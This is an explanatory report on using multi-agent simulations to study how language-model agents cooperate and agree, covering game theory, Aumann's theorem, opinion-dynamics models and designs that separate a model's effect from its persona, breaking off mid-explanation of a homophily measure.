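# Multi-agent simulation as a way to study how differently designed AI agents cooperate and disagree under shifting information

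## What a simulation of interacting AI agents consists of

A multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several programs, called agents, act in a shared situation while a researcher records what they do. The agents may haggle over a price, divide a scarce resource, vote, or argue about which option the evidence supports. Researchers have run such experiments since the late 1970s, at first with agents that followed a few written rules. Many of today's agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next.

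These simulations have attracted recent interest because developers increasingly deploy language-model agents where they may meet people and other agents, a trend that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. An agent that works well with copies of itself may do badly with an unfamiliar one, and two agents that agree may stop agreeing when the facts change. In a simulation, a researcher can change one thing, such as the language model behind one agent or the facts it receives, then run the whole situation again and see whether the group still cooperates or agrees.

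### Agents, scenarios and runs

An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions or messages, and keeps some record of what has happened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that wraps around the model and controls each call to it. This code is also called a scaffold, and the trained language model inside it is called the base model. On its own, a base model takes in text, returns text and retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to supply any continuity the agent has.

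An agent built on a language model usually has a profile, a memory, a planning routine and some means of acting, such as software tools, according to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. The profile, or persona, is a passage in the prompt that gives the agent a role, a character or a set of values. In older agents, a programmer wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans in readable code. A language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can simply look it up, so researchers have to put the agent in a situation and observe what it does.

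Smith and colleagues express the same arrangement as a formula, π = LLM(f(*o*)). Here *o* is the latest observation, f is the scaffold, which turns that observation into text for the model, and LLM is the base model, which assigns probabilities to the possible replies. The result, π, is the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts. Changing the model, the persona or the memory code changes π. Each reply is drawn from those probabilities, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation, and a single run shows very little about how it tends to act.

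The scaffold can account for much of an agent's performance. Van Duijn and colleagues describe tests with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which every move depends on what one's partner believes. The best language-model agent, which used GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum score when its scaffold made it reason about the partner and check its own moves. Without those steps, its score fell to nearly zero. GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the two versions is a good reason to report the whole agent and not just the model's name.

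The scenario is the situation the agents share, with its rules, possible actions, facts and payoffs. Smith and colleagues describe the rules with four items, ⟨S, O, A, p⟩. S is the set of states the situation can be in, O covers what each agent can observe, and A covers what each can do. p gives the probabilities of the next state and the next observations, based on the current state and every agent's action. Because p depends on every agent's action, one agent need not determine the outcome alone. Each agent receives its own observation, so agents can also have different information. In a hidden-profile task, for example, they can identify the right option only by pooling what each knows privately.

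A run is one complete execution of a scenario from start to end. One scenario in Smith and colleagues' study concerns a labour dispute: if enough workers strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise wages for everyone, but each worker is tempted to keep working and collect the day's pay. A run of such a scenario goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher sets up the agents, each with its base model, persona and starting memories, and fixes the opening state, such as the current wage and the number of workers.
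2. The program sends each agent its observation, for example the news of a wage cut.
3. Each agent returns a message or an action. It may try to talk a colleague round, join the strike or go to work.
4. The program updates the scenario. It counts the strikers, works out whether the boss gives way and pays the wages due.
5. It records the day and returns to step 2 until the last day is over.

The order of turns in step 3 is easy to overlook, but it can affect the results. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simultaneous turns, which suit a market where everyone submits orders at once; sequential turns, which suit a conversation; and asynchronous operation, in which agents act whenever they like, as on social media. If two agents speak in sequence, the second has already read the first one's opinion, which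 may partly explain any agreement between them. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) warns that scheduling, the interaction protocol and the starting information can dominate a simulation's results, and that the wording of a persona can also shift them.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Much of the vocabulary for cooperation comes from game theory, and one small game can introduce it. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking. The table gives the payoffs, A's first.

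| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do, so defection is A's best response in both cases. Cooperation is a dominated action, because an alternative earns more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players choose their best response, both defect and earn 1 each.

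That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Yet both players would rather get 2 each from mutual cooperation than 1 each from mutual defection. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all are better off if all cooperate.

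Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) state the general conditions for a prisoner's dilemma in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator. The game needs T > R > P > S, which holds here as 3 > 2 > 1 > 0, and 2R > T + S, which holds as 4 > 3. The second condition matters when the game repeats, because without it two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

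An agent that cooperates in a single round is certain to give up a point. It may do so because it puts some weight on the other agent's payoff, because it misread the payoff table, or because it carried over a habit from its training text. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

When a game is repeated, players can react to each other's earlier moves. Tit for Tat, for example, is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. In ten rounds of self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, two Tit for Tat players earn 20 points each, while two players that always defect earn 10 each. In ten rounds of cross-play, where agents with different designs meet, Tit for Tat loses the first round to the constant defector and defects from then on. It finishes with 9 points and the defector with 12.

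Which design is better depends on the mix of partners. If a share *x* of possible partners plays Tit for Tat and the rest always defect, Tit for Tat earns 9 + 11*x* points per match on average and the defector earns 10 + 2*x*. Tit for Tat therefore scores higher on average when *x* exceeds one ninth, even though it never outscores its opponent within a match. Running only the self-play matches would miss the points Tit for Tat loses to a defector, and running only the direct contest would rank the two designs in the wrong order for most populations.

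### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

Robert Axelrod used a computer to study this kind of question in the late 1970s. According to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, he came to game theory out of concern about international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. He invited people to submit programs to tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. Tit for Tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

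For the second tournament, Axelrod hid the length of the matches, because a player that knows which round is last can defect in it without fear of retaliation. He credited Tit for Tat's success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outscore its partner, and it is simple.

To see how much luck affected the result, Knight and colleagues got the surviving code of the 63 entries working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit for Tat came first overall and won about 63% of the reruns. A more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%, so the original tournament could have had a different winner. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth place. Its code contained a variable with no starting value, and it remains unclear whether this affected the 1980 ranking. When the researchers added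 newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat. Some lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and under noise, which sometimes changes a player's intended move.

Axelrod's contestants wrote their strategies by hand. Later researchers let programs find their own through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring reward. *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) presents an open library of old entries for rerunning such tournaments. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) used this library to train new players against existing ones, and claims that the resulting strategies were the best-performing of the time. Because trained agents fit the partners they trained with,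 the Melting Pot benchmark tested them with unfamiliar co-players and in new scenarios. Van Duijn and colleagues report a later comparison in cooperative games, in which trained agents did sharply worse with partners they had not met before, whereas language-model agents, which had no special training for the games, did no worse.

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, made language-model agents widely known. It placed 25 agents in a small simulated town resembling the video game The Sims. Each agent had a persona and a growing record of its experiences. The scaffold retrieved relevant entries from that record and had the model draw more general reflections from them. In the best-known episode, a user suggested a Valentine's Day party, and agents passed on invitations and attended the party.

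*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a general library for building such worlds, later the same year. Concordia relies on a Game Master, a role borrowed from tabletop role-playing games. An agent describes in ordinary language what it wants to do. The Game Master, usually a language model with some code around it, decides what happens, tells the agents what they can observe and tracks quantities such as money, so that agents can't spend more than they have. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compared Concordia with multi-agent reinforcement learning in simulated worlds with different governing systems.

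Concordia was also the test bed for a 2024 contest in the tradition of Axelrod's tournaments. Smith and colleagues report that 25 teams submitted agents. Every team had to use the same base model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the scaffold, so differences in scores could not come from a stronger model. The organisers varied which agents played together. In "resident" mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and the organisers' own agents the minority, which tests whether cooperation survives a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, a single submitted agent joined a majority of strangers and had to pick up their habits. Finally, the best agents played with one another in cross-play.

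The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a plain "rational agent" baseline. Persuasion and enforcing norms were the hardest tasks for the agents. Several participants had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their scaffolds to those cases. These results come from one small 2024 model, so the figures are out of date, but separating rules from partners is still useful.

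### AI agents as the object of study and as stand-ins for people

Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the users of these simulations by their goals. The "Evaluationist" studies the AI agents themselves, to learn which systems perform better and in which contexts. The "Simulationist" uses the agents as stand-ins for people, to model real social life. The "Dramatist" wants a good story. The first two may use the same software and produce similar logs, so readers easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

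In a hypothetical run, two copies of one model are given short prompts, one with the persona of a dairy farmer and the other with that of an environmental campaigner, and they fail to agree on a water tax. This run shows that short prompts can be enough to make copies of the same model disagree. It cannot show anything about real farmers and campaigners until someone has compared such agents with them.

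*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that language-model agents vary less than people do and tend to fall back on high-probability answers. This is a defect when the agents stand in for people, but it is a useful finding when the study is about AI agents themselves, since a company that puts ten copies of one model on a problem should expect the same narrow range of answers.

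Simulations that stand in for people therefore have a different standard of proof from studies of AI agents themselves. According to the original Concordia paper, a stand-in simulation succeeds when inferences from the model carry over to real life. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses simulation this way to recreate psychology experiments with Concordia agents, and *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) checks simulated computer users against established findings about real ones. Li and Tao argue that much of the field stops short of such checks and treats a plausible transcript as evidence, although an agent can sound like a voter or a patient and still reach its decisions by a process no voter or patient uses. That objection doesn't apply to studies of AI agents, where researchers have to ask whether the agent would behave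 in deployment as it did in the scenario.

This report is about AI agents themselves. It draws on research that uses agents as stand-ins for people only where that research bears on method. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed tasks and predictable loops cannot capture real societies, and call for open-ended simulations in which agents and their environment change each other. This is a strong objection to simulations meant to model society. For comparing AI designs, however, a fixed scenario has a clear advantage, because a researcher can trace a difference to the agents only if the rules and partners stay the same from run to run. Such a test does not show how the agents would behave if the rules or partners changed.

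## Why reasoners with known rules agree or disagree

Agreement is easiest to explain when the agents' rules are fully known, as they are when a programmer has written them. For the simplest agents, a mathematical proof can replace a simulation. Economists and philosophers did much of this work before language models existed. Their results provide a baseline by showing what a group should do if its members reason in a particular way.

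### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. An agent starts with some probability that the coin is biased, which is its prior. It then sees one toss and moves to a new probability, its posterior. The standard way to get from one to the other is Bayes's rule:

P(biased | heads) = P(heads | biased) × P(biased) / P(heads)

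A toss of heads raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62. In the table below, agent A always starts at 0.5, sees heads and applies Bayes's rule. Agent B differs from A in one respect per row.

| What differs | Agent B | A's posterior | B's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | sees tails | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Prior | starts at 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Updating rule | adds a bonus of 0.1 for the hypothesis that better explains the toss | 0.62 | 0.67 |

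The way to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. Agents that saw different tosses can tell each other the results, and then both know of one head and one tail and arrive at 0.39. This doesn't help agents with different priors, because they saw the same toss. More shared evidence does bring them closer. After ten heads in a row, the agent that started at 0.5 is at 0.99 and the agent that started at 0.1 is at 0.92. Agents with different updating rules can keep interpreting the same evidence differently as long as it is inconclusive.

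### Aumann's agreement theorem

The best-known result in this area is about agents that differ only in their evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have seen quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

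- Both agents start from the same prior.
- Both update by Bayes's rule, on information that is incomplete but never false.
- Each knows which situations the other can tell apart.
- The posteriors are common knowledge. Both agents know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof treats an agent's information as sorting the possible states of the world into cells. The agent can tell which cell it is in, but not which state within the cell is the true one. The smallest set of states that the two agents have common knowledge of being in is made up of whole cells of agent 1, and also of whole cells of agent 2. If it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for the event is *q*₁, then agent 1 must have that posterior in each of its cells in the set, so the probability of the event across the whole set is also *q*₁. The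 same argument for agent 2 gives *q*₂. Both calculations use the same set and the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Common knowledge requires more than each agent knowing the other's posterior. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states in which two agents know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Agent 1 can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and agent 2 can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. They estimate the probability of the event {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But agent 2 can't exclude state 3. In that state, agent 1 would know only that the state was 3 or 4, so it couldn't tell whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Agent 2 therefore doesn't know that agent 1 knows its posterior, so the posteriors aren't common knowledge and the proof doesn't apply.

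The economist John Harsanyi had argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, and that this might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. It might also mean that people make systematic errors when they calculate posteriors, which would be a difference in updating rather than in priors. In *Diverging Opinions* (2012), human subjects continued to disagree even though they had enough information for their disagreement to vanish.

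### Reaching agreement by announcing probabilities

Aumann's theorem describes agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how agents could reach that common knowledge by talking. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the result. Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current probability for an event. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. If the number of states is finite, the announcements eventually stop changing, and the two agents then agree.

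Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with nine equally likely states. Agent 1 can tell only which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Agent 2 can tell only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. Liang has both agents announce at once, but the logic is easier to follow if they take turns.

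| Turn | Speaker | Announcement | States this rules out | States left for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

In turn 1, agent 1 knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Only one of these belongs to the event, so it announces 1/3. It would also have announced 1/3 if it had seen {4, 5, 6}, but 0 if it had seen {7, 8, 9}. The announcement therefore rules out 7, 8 and 9. Agent 2 had already excluded those states, so its probability doesn't change.

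In turn 2, agent 2 knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of the four belong to the event, so it announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 in state 5 or 6, so the announcement rules out those states as well. Agent 1 had already excluded them, so its probability doesn't change either.

In turn 3, agent 1 announces 1/3 again, but this time it gives agent 2 new information. If the true state had been 4, agent 1 would have started with {4, 5, 6}, ruled out 5 and 6 by now, and announced 1. Since it announced 1/3, agent 2 can rule out 4. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, so agent 2 also announces 1/3 in turn 4.

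*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum review of the 1982 paper, points out that each agent treats the other's number as evidence about what the other must have seen, rather than haggling over it. Neither agent ever announces 5/12, which would be the compromise between 1/3 and 1/2. The agents can also look very stubborn from outside. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis note that for any number of rounds, there is a case in which two rational agents repeat two different opinions for that long and then suddenly agree.

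Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that the agents have used all their evidence. The forum review gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and announce the probability that the two rolls match. Both announce 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start and learn nothing. If they told each other their rolls, they would know the answer. The failure depends on the faces having exactly equal odds. If the dice were slightly unfair and all six faces had different odds, the announced probability would reveal the roll. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In an example from the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), two scientists run experiments and exchange estimates of the probability of an event that is false. They begin at 75% and end up agreeing on 78%, which is further from the truth.

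Agreement depends heavily on the assumptions. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) points out that agents with different priors may disagree forever, however often they make announcements. According to *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022), the equality also depends on the rule by which agents condition on what they know. *Learning to Agree under Pseudo-Reciprocity* (2026) studies agents on a fixed network who hear from only some of the others. Each agent must still know what the others can distinguish, how they turn information into messages, and who is connected to whom, because otherwise it can't work out which states a message excludes.

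Another assumption is that agents only rule states out and never have to retract a belief. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that no established theory explains how to update a joint model of several agents' beliefs when one of those beliefs turns out to be false. They adapt the standard conditions for rational belief revision from single agents to groups. A simple revision rule meets all the basic conditions but fails one of the further conditions for repeated revisions.

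### Agents that average nearby opinions

Most rule-based simulations use agents that reason much more simply than Aumann's. An agent in an averaging model moves its opinion towards the opinions around it, without working out what a speaker must have seen. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002) begins with the classical version, in which an opinion is a number and each agent repeatedly replaces its own with a weighted average of everyone's. The group always approaches consensus if the weights are fixed and, for every pair of agents, there is some agent to whom both give weight.

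Real communities often stay divided, so the classical model predicts too much agreement. Letting agents grow more stubborn over time can prevent consensus, but only if they do so fast enough. Hegselmann and Krause describe two agents, one of whom never moves. If the other gives the fixed agent's opinion a weight of 1/*t* in round *t*, starting from round 2, the two still approach consensus, but with a weight of 1/*t*² the gap between them only shrinks toward half its original size.

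Their main model, bounded confidence, has agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 / |*I*ᵢ|) × Σ *x*ⱼ(*t*), summed over all *j* in *I*ᵢ, where *I*ᵢ = { *j* : |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ ε }

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the opinion of agent *i* in round *t*, and the confidence level ε is the largest difference of opinion an agent will tolerate. *I*ᵢ is the set of agents whose opinions are within ε of agent *i*'s, including agent *i* itself, and |*I*ᵢ| is its size. Each agent's next opinion is the unweighted average of the opinions in that set.

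Suppose five agents start with opinions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. If the confidence level ε is 0.25, the lower three hear only one another and all move to 0.2, while the upper two move to 0.75. The two groups are then 0.55 apart, too far to hear each other, so their opinions stop changing. If ε is 0.45, the agents at 0.3 and 0.7 can hear each other, and as they move closer, their neighbours do too. After three rounds all five agents are at about 0.41. Only the confidence level differs between the two cases, so it alone accounts for the different outcomes.

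Hegselmann and Krause gave every agent the same confidence level in their main analysis. Later simulations mixed open-minded and closed-minded agents, and showed that such a group can reach consensus even when both confidence levels are well below what a uniform group would need. Testing each type separately would therefore have wrongly predicted that the mixed group could not reach consensus.

The original model also contains no evidence, so there is no reason to think the consensus at 0.41 is correct. According to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), Hegselmann and Krause later treated one opinion value as the truth. The paper's more basic objection is that people don't usually communicate by exchanging exact numbers. They assert claims, and an averaging model doesn't represent the reasons behind them.

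### Agents that share experimental results

In another family of models, the agents gather evidence and can be right or wrong. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the framework in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Option A is well understood and succeeds half the time. Option B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and the agents don't know which. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how such a simulation runs:

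1. Each agent receives a random starting probability, between 0 and 1, that B is better.
2. It tries whichever option it currently thinks is better and observes how often that option succeeds.
3. It updates by Bayes's rule on its own results and on those of its neighbours in the network.
4. The cycle repeats, and in many cases the whole group settles on one option.

An agent that prefers A, whose success rate is already known, stops testing B. If every agent comes to prefer A, the group gets no new evidence about B and can't correct its mistake if B is better.

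Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members are less aware of one another's results. To see how this can happen, suppose B succeeds 60% of the time but might, as far as the agents know, succeed only 40% of the time. An agent that tries B ten times will get fewer than five successes in about 17% of cases. Four successes divide the odds that B is better by 2.25. If this is the only news about B in that round, everyone who hears it and had thought B less than about 69% likely to be better gives B up. Everyone hears it in a fully connected group, but in a sparse network only the agent's neighbours do, and agents elsewhere continue testing B long enough for the bad luck to average out. However, Zollman also found a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and how quickly it reaches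 a correct conclusion.

Later work made the first finding look much less general. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the parameters and found that the benefit of fewer connections isn't robust. The example above suggests why. If each agent tries B a hundred times per round instead of ten, the chance that fewer than half the trials succeed drops from about 17% to about 2%, so the group needs much less protection from bad luck. Zollman himself concluded in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012) that more contact can help a group find both consensus and truth but doesn't always do so. Anyone applying the 2007 result to a new kind of group should first check how hard the problem is and how much evidence each member collects.

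Other researchers have used the same framework to produce lasting disagreement. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), agents place less trust in evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own, and the group can split into stable camps even though everyone keeps testing and sharing results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* adds policy makers, who listen to scientists without doing experiments, and a propagandist, who watches all the scientists and reports to the policy makers. The propagandist can mislead the policy makers without faking any results, by passing on only those that favour the worse option. The policy makers and the scientists then disagree because they have seen different evidence.

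### Bayes's rule and inference to the best explanation

All the agents in Zollman's model update in the same way. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers changed the updating rule itself in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017). Inference to the best explanation means favouring the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. To turn this into a rule for probabilities, one can start from Bayes's rule and add a bonus:

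P_new(H) = [P(H) × P(E | H) + *b*(H, E)] / (the sum of the same expression over all hypotheses)

The bonus *b* is positive for the hypothesis H that best explains the evidence E, and zero for the others. Agent B in the last row of the coin table uses this rule. The biased coin explains heads better than the fair coin does, so its score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The fair coin's score is 0.25, so the probability of bias becomes 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

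Douven and Wenmackers placed such agents in a variant of the Hegselmann–Krause model, where they received evidence directly from the world and also took account of each other's beliefs. Groups that used the explanatory rule did better than groups that used Bayes's rule on every criterion Douven and Wenmackers considered desirable. This was surprising because philosophers often treat Bayes's rule as the standard of rational updating.

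In *On the Pragmatic and Epistemic Virtues of Inference to the Best Explanation* (2021), Richard Pettigrew disputed this conclusion and argued that Bayes's rule is the only rational way to respond to evidence. In the coin example, 0.67 is closer to the truth than 0.62 if the coin is biased, but further away if it is fair. Averaged over both possibilities, weighted by the prior, the explanatory agent is overconfident. Moving faster can still help it in a simulation that rewards speed, or in one where the hypotheses that receive the bonus tend to be true. The simulations show that a rule's performance in a group has to be tested in a group, but they don't establish that one rule is better in general.

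### From known rules to language models

When agents follow known rules, researchers can identify exactly what causes them to agree or disagree. In the five-agent example, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.45 turns two camps into a consensus, and only ε could have caused the change. A language model has no written updating rule, and it receives sentences rather than probabilities, so researchers can't use a proof about Bayesian agents to predict what it will do when a partner disagrees with it.

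An observer can't reliably infer the agents' rule from a transcript of their conversation either. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational agents with a common prior, given suitable private information. In one of their examples, two agents agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then both jump to 3/4. The one exception is that if an agent announces 0 or 1 and its partner doesn't agree at once, at least one of them isn't reasoning in this way. Otherwise, an observer who doesn't know the agents' private information can't rule out ideal reasoning because an agent holds firm, changes its mind suddenly or goes back and forth.

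A researcher who sets up the scenario knows the nine states and what information each of the two agents has, so a stricter test is possible. Bayesian agents taking turns in this scenario can only announce 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3. If two language-model agents announce anything else, they haven't followed the Bayesian procedure, though the mismatch doesn't show what procedure they did follow. A match would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the example appears in published lecture notes and a model may have learned the answer in training. Changing the states and the event would guard against that.

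## Separating the effect of the model from the effect of its role

To find out why language-model agents agree or disagree, a researcher has to change one part of an agent at a time and see whether the group behaves differently.

### Ways in which two agents can differ

| Part of the agent | What can differ | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Size, architecture, training text | Swap the model and keep every prompt and all the code |
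| Later training | How the developer turned the base into an assistant | Compare versions built on the same base |
| Persona | Role, character or values in the prompt | Rewrite that passage only |
| Scaffold | Tools, turn order, required reasoning steps | Run the same model and prompt through different code |
| Memory | How much the agent keeps, and what it retrieves | Lengthen or shorten the record |
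| Stated goal | What the prompt asks the agent to achieve | Change "earn the most points" to "earn the most points as a group" |

Two agents that match in every row can still give different answers because of random sampling. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) counts this randomness as a separate source of diversity, alongside the prompted perspective and the underlying model.

Suppose a researcher runs one agent on Claude with a cautious persona and another on GPT with an ambitious one, and they disagree on 40% of questions. The models, the personas or some combination may have caused this. More runs would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not separate these causes. Published work has this problem too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier pilot in which a team improved when the stronger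 of two models checked the weaker one's plan, and got worse when they swapped roles. The two models came from different companies, so the pilot could not separate the effect of a model's strength from that of the company that made it.

A model's brand name is a poor guide to whether it will behave differently from another model. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one small Llama model, which share a base but differ in their later training. Each version replied to a forum thread in which one of the four had already replied. A version trained on the output of a reasoning model hedged, or softened its claims, in 34% of replies when the earlier reply came from a copy of itself, and in 16% when it came from either of two versions trained with another method. That gap was larger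 than any hedging gap the researchers found between four models of different families. They detected hedging with a list of 18 cues, which agreed only fairly well with a language-model judge on these texts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to report a model's exact version and not just its family.

### Crossing models with facts

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) distinguishes parametric diversity, where agents run on different models, from contextual diversity, where they hold different documents, memories or tools. The basic way to separate their effects is to run all four combinations of same or different model with same or different context. The percentages below are invented and show how often two agents choose the same option.

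| | Same facts | Different facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 90% | 70% |
| **Different models** | 80% | 40% |

Agents with the same model and the same facts disagree 10% of the time, which is the amount that random sampling alone produces. Changing only the model lowers agreement by another 10 points, and changing only the facts lowers it by 20. If the two effects added up, agents that differed in both would agree 60% of the time. They agree 40% of the time, so 20 points of disagreement appear only when both differ. That could happen if one model tends to believe what its partner reports and the other doesn't. A study that compared only agents that matched in both with agents that differed in both would find a 50-point drop in agreement, but couldn't tell how much of it came from the model, the facts, or the combination.

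If models X and Y are under study, the "same model" row should include both pairs of X and pairs of Y. Suppose two Xs agree 90% of the time, two Ys 70% and a mixed pair 80%. The mixed pair's rate is halfway between the other two, so Y's lower rate of agreement explains the drop from 90%. If the row included only pairs of X, mixing the models would seem to reduce agreement.

Even a properly crossed experiment can mislead if one case dominates it. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) had teams of agents propose solutions to optimisation problems, varying both whether a team used the same model or different ones and which of two methods combined the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, using different models raised the score by 0.188, while the method of combining proposals made almost no difference. But the crossed experiment covered only three tasks, and without one of them, a mathematical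 problem named after Erdős, the gain shrank to 0.014 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. On that problem GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer every time and scored 0.71, while Claude and Gemini scored below 0.15, so much of the benefit of diversity came from including a model that had a good stock answer.

### Rotating personas across models

With dozens of personas, a researcher can rotate them across models. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) did this in a simulated social network. Its personas came from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents. Each prompt contained the name, bio and up to five old posts of one Moltbook account, and never mentioned the model behind the agent. The researchers split the personas into equal sets, gave each set to one model and ran the simulation. They then reassigned the sets and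 ran it again, so the same persona might use OpenAI's model in one run and Mistral's in another.

The five models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and each comes from a different company. Of the 214 runs, 100 had two models and 20 agents, 90 had three models and 30 agents, and 24 had four models and 40 agents. Each run lasted 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents acted in each step. An active agent saw a summary of its recent activity, a reminder of its persona and a feed of up to 20 posts, and then wrote a post or a comment.

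To measure who commented on whom, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the actual comments with what random mixing would produce:

*H*(X→Y) = (observed share / expected share) − 1

The observed share is the fraction of all comments that agents running on model X wrote to agents running on model Y. The expected share is (*n*_X / *n*) × (*n*_Y / (*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *n*_X and *n*_Y are the numbers running on X and Y. If X and Y are the same model, *n*_Y − 1 replaces *n*_Y, because the count leaves out agents' comments on their own posts.

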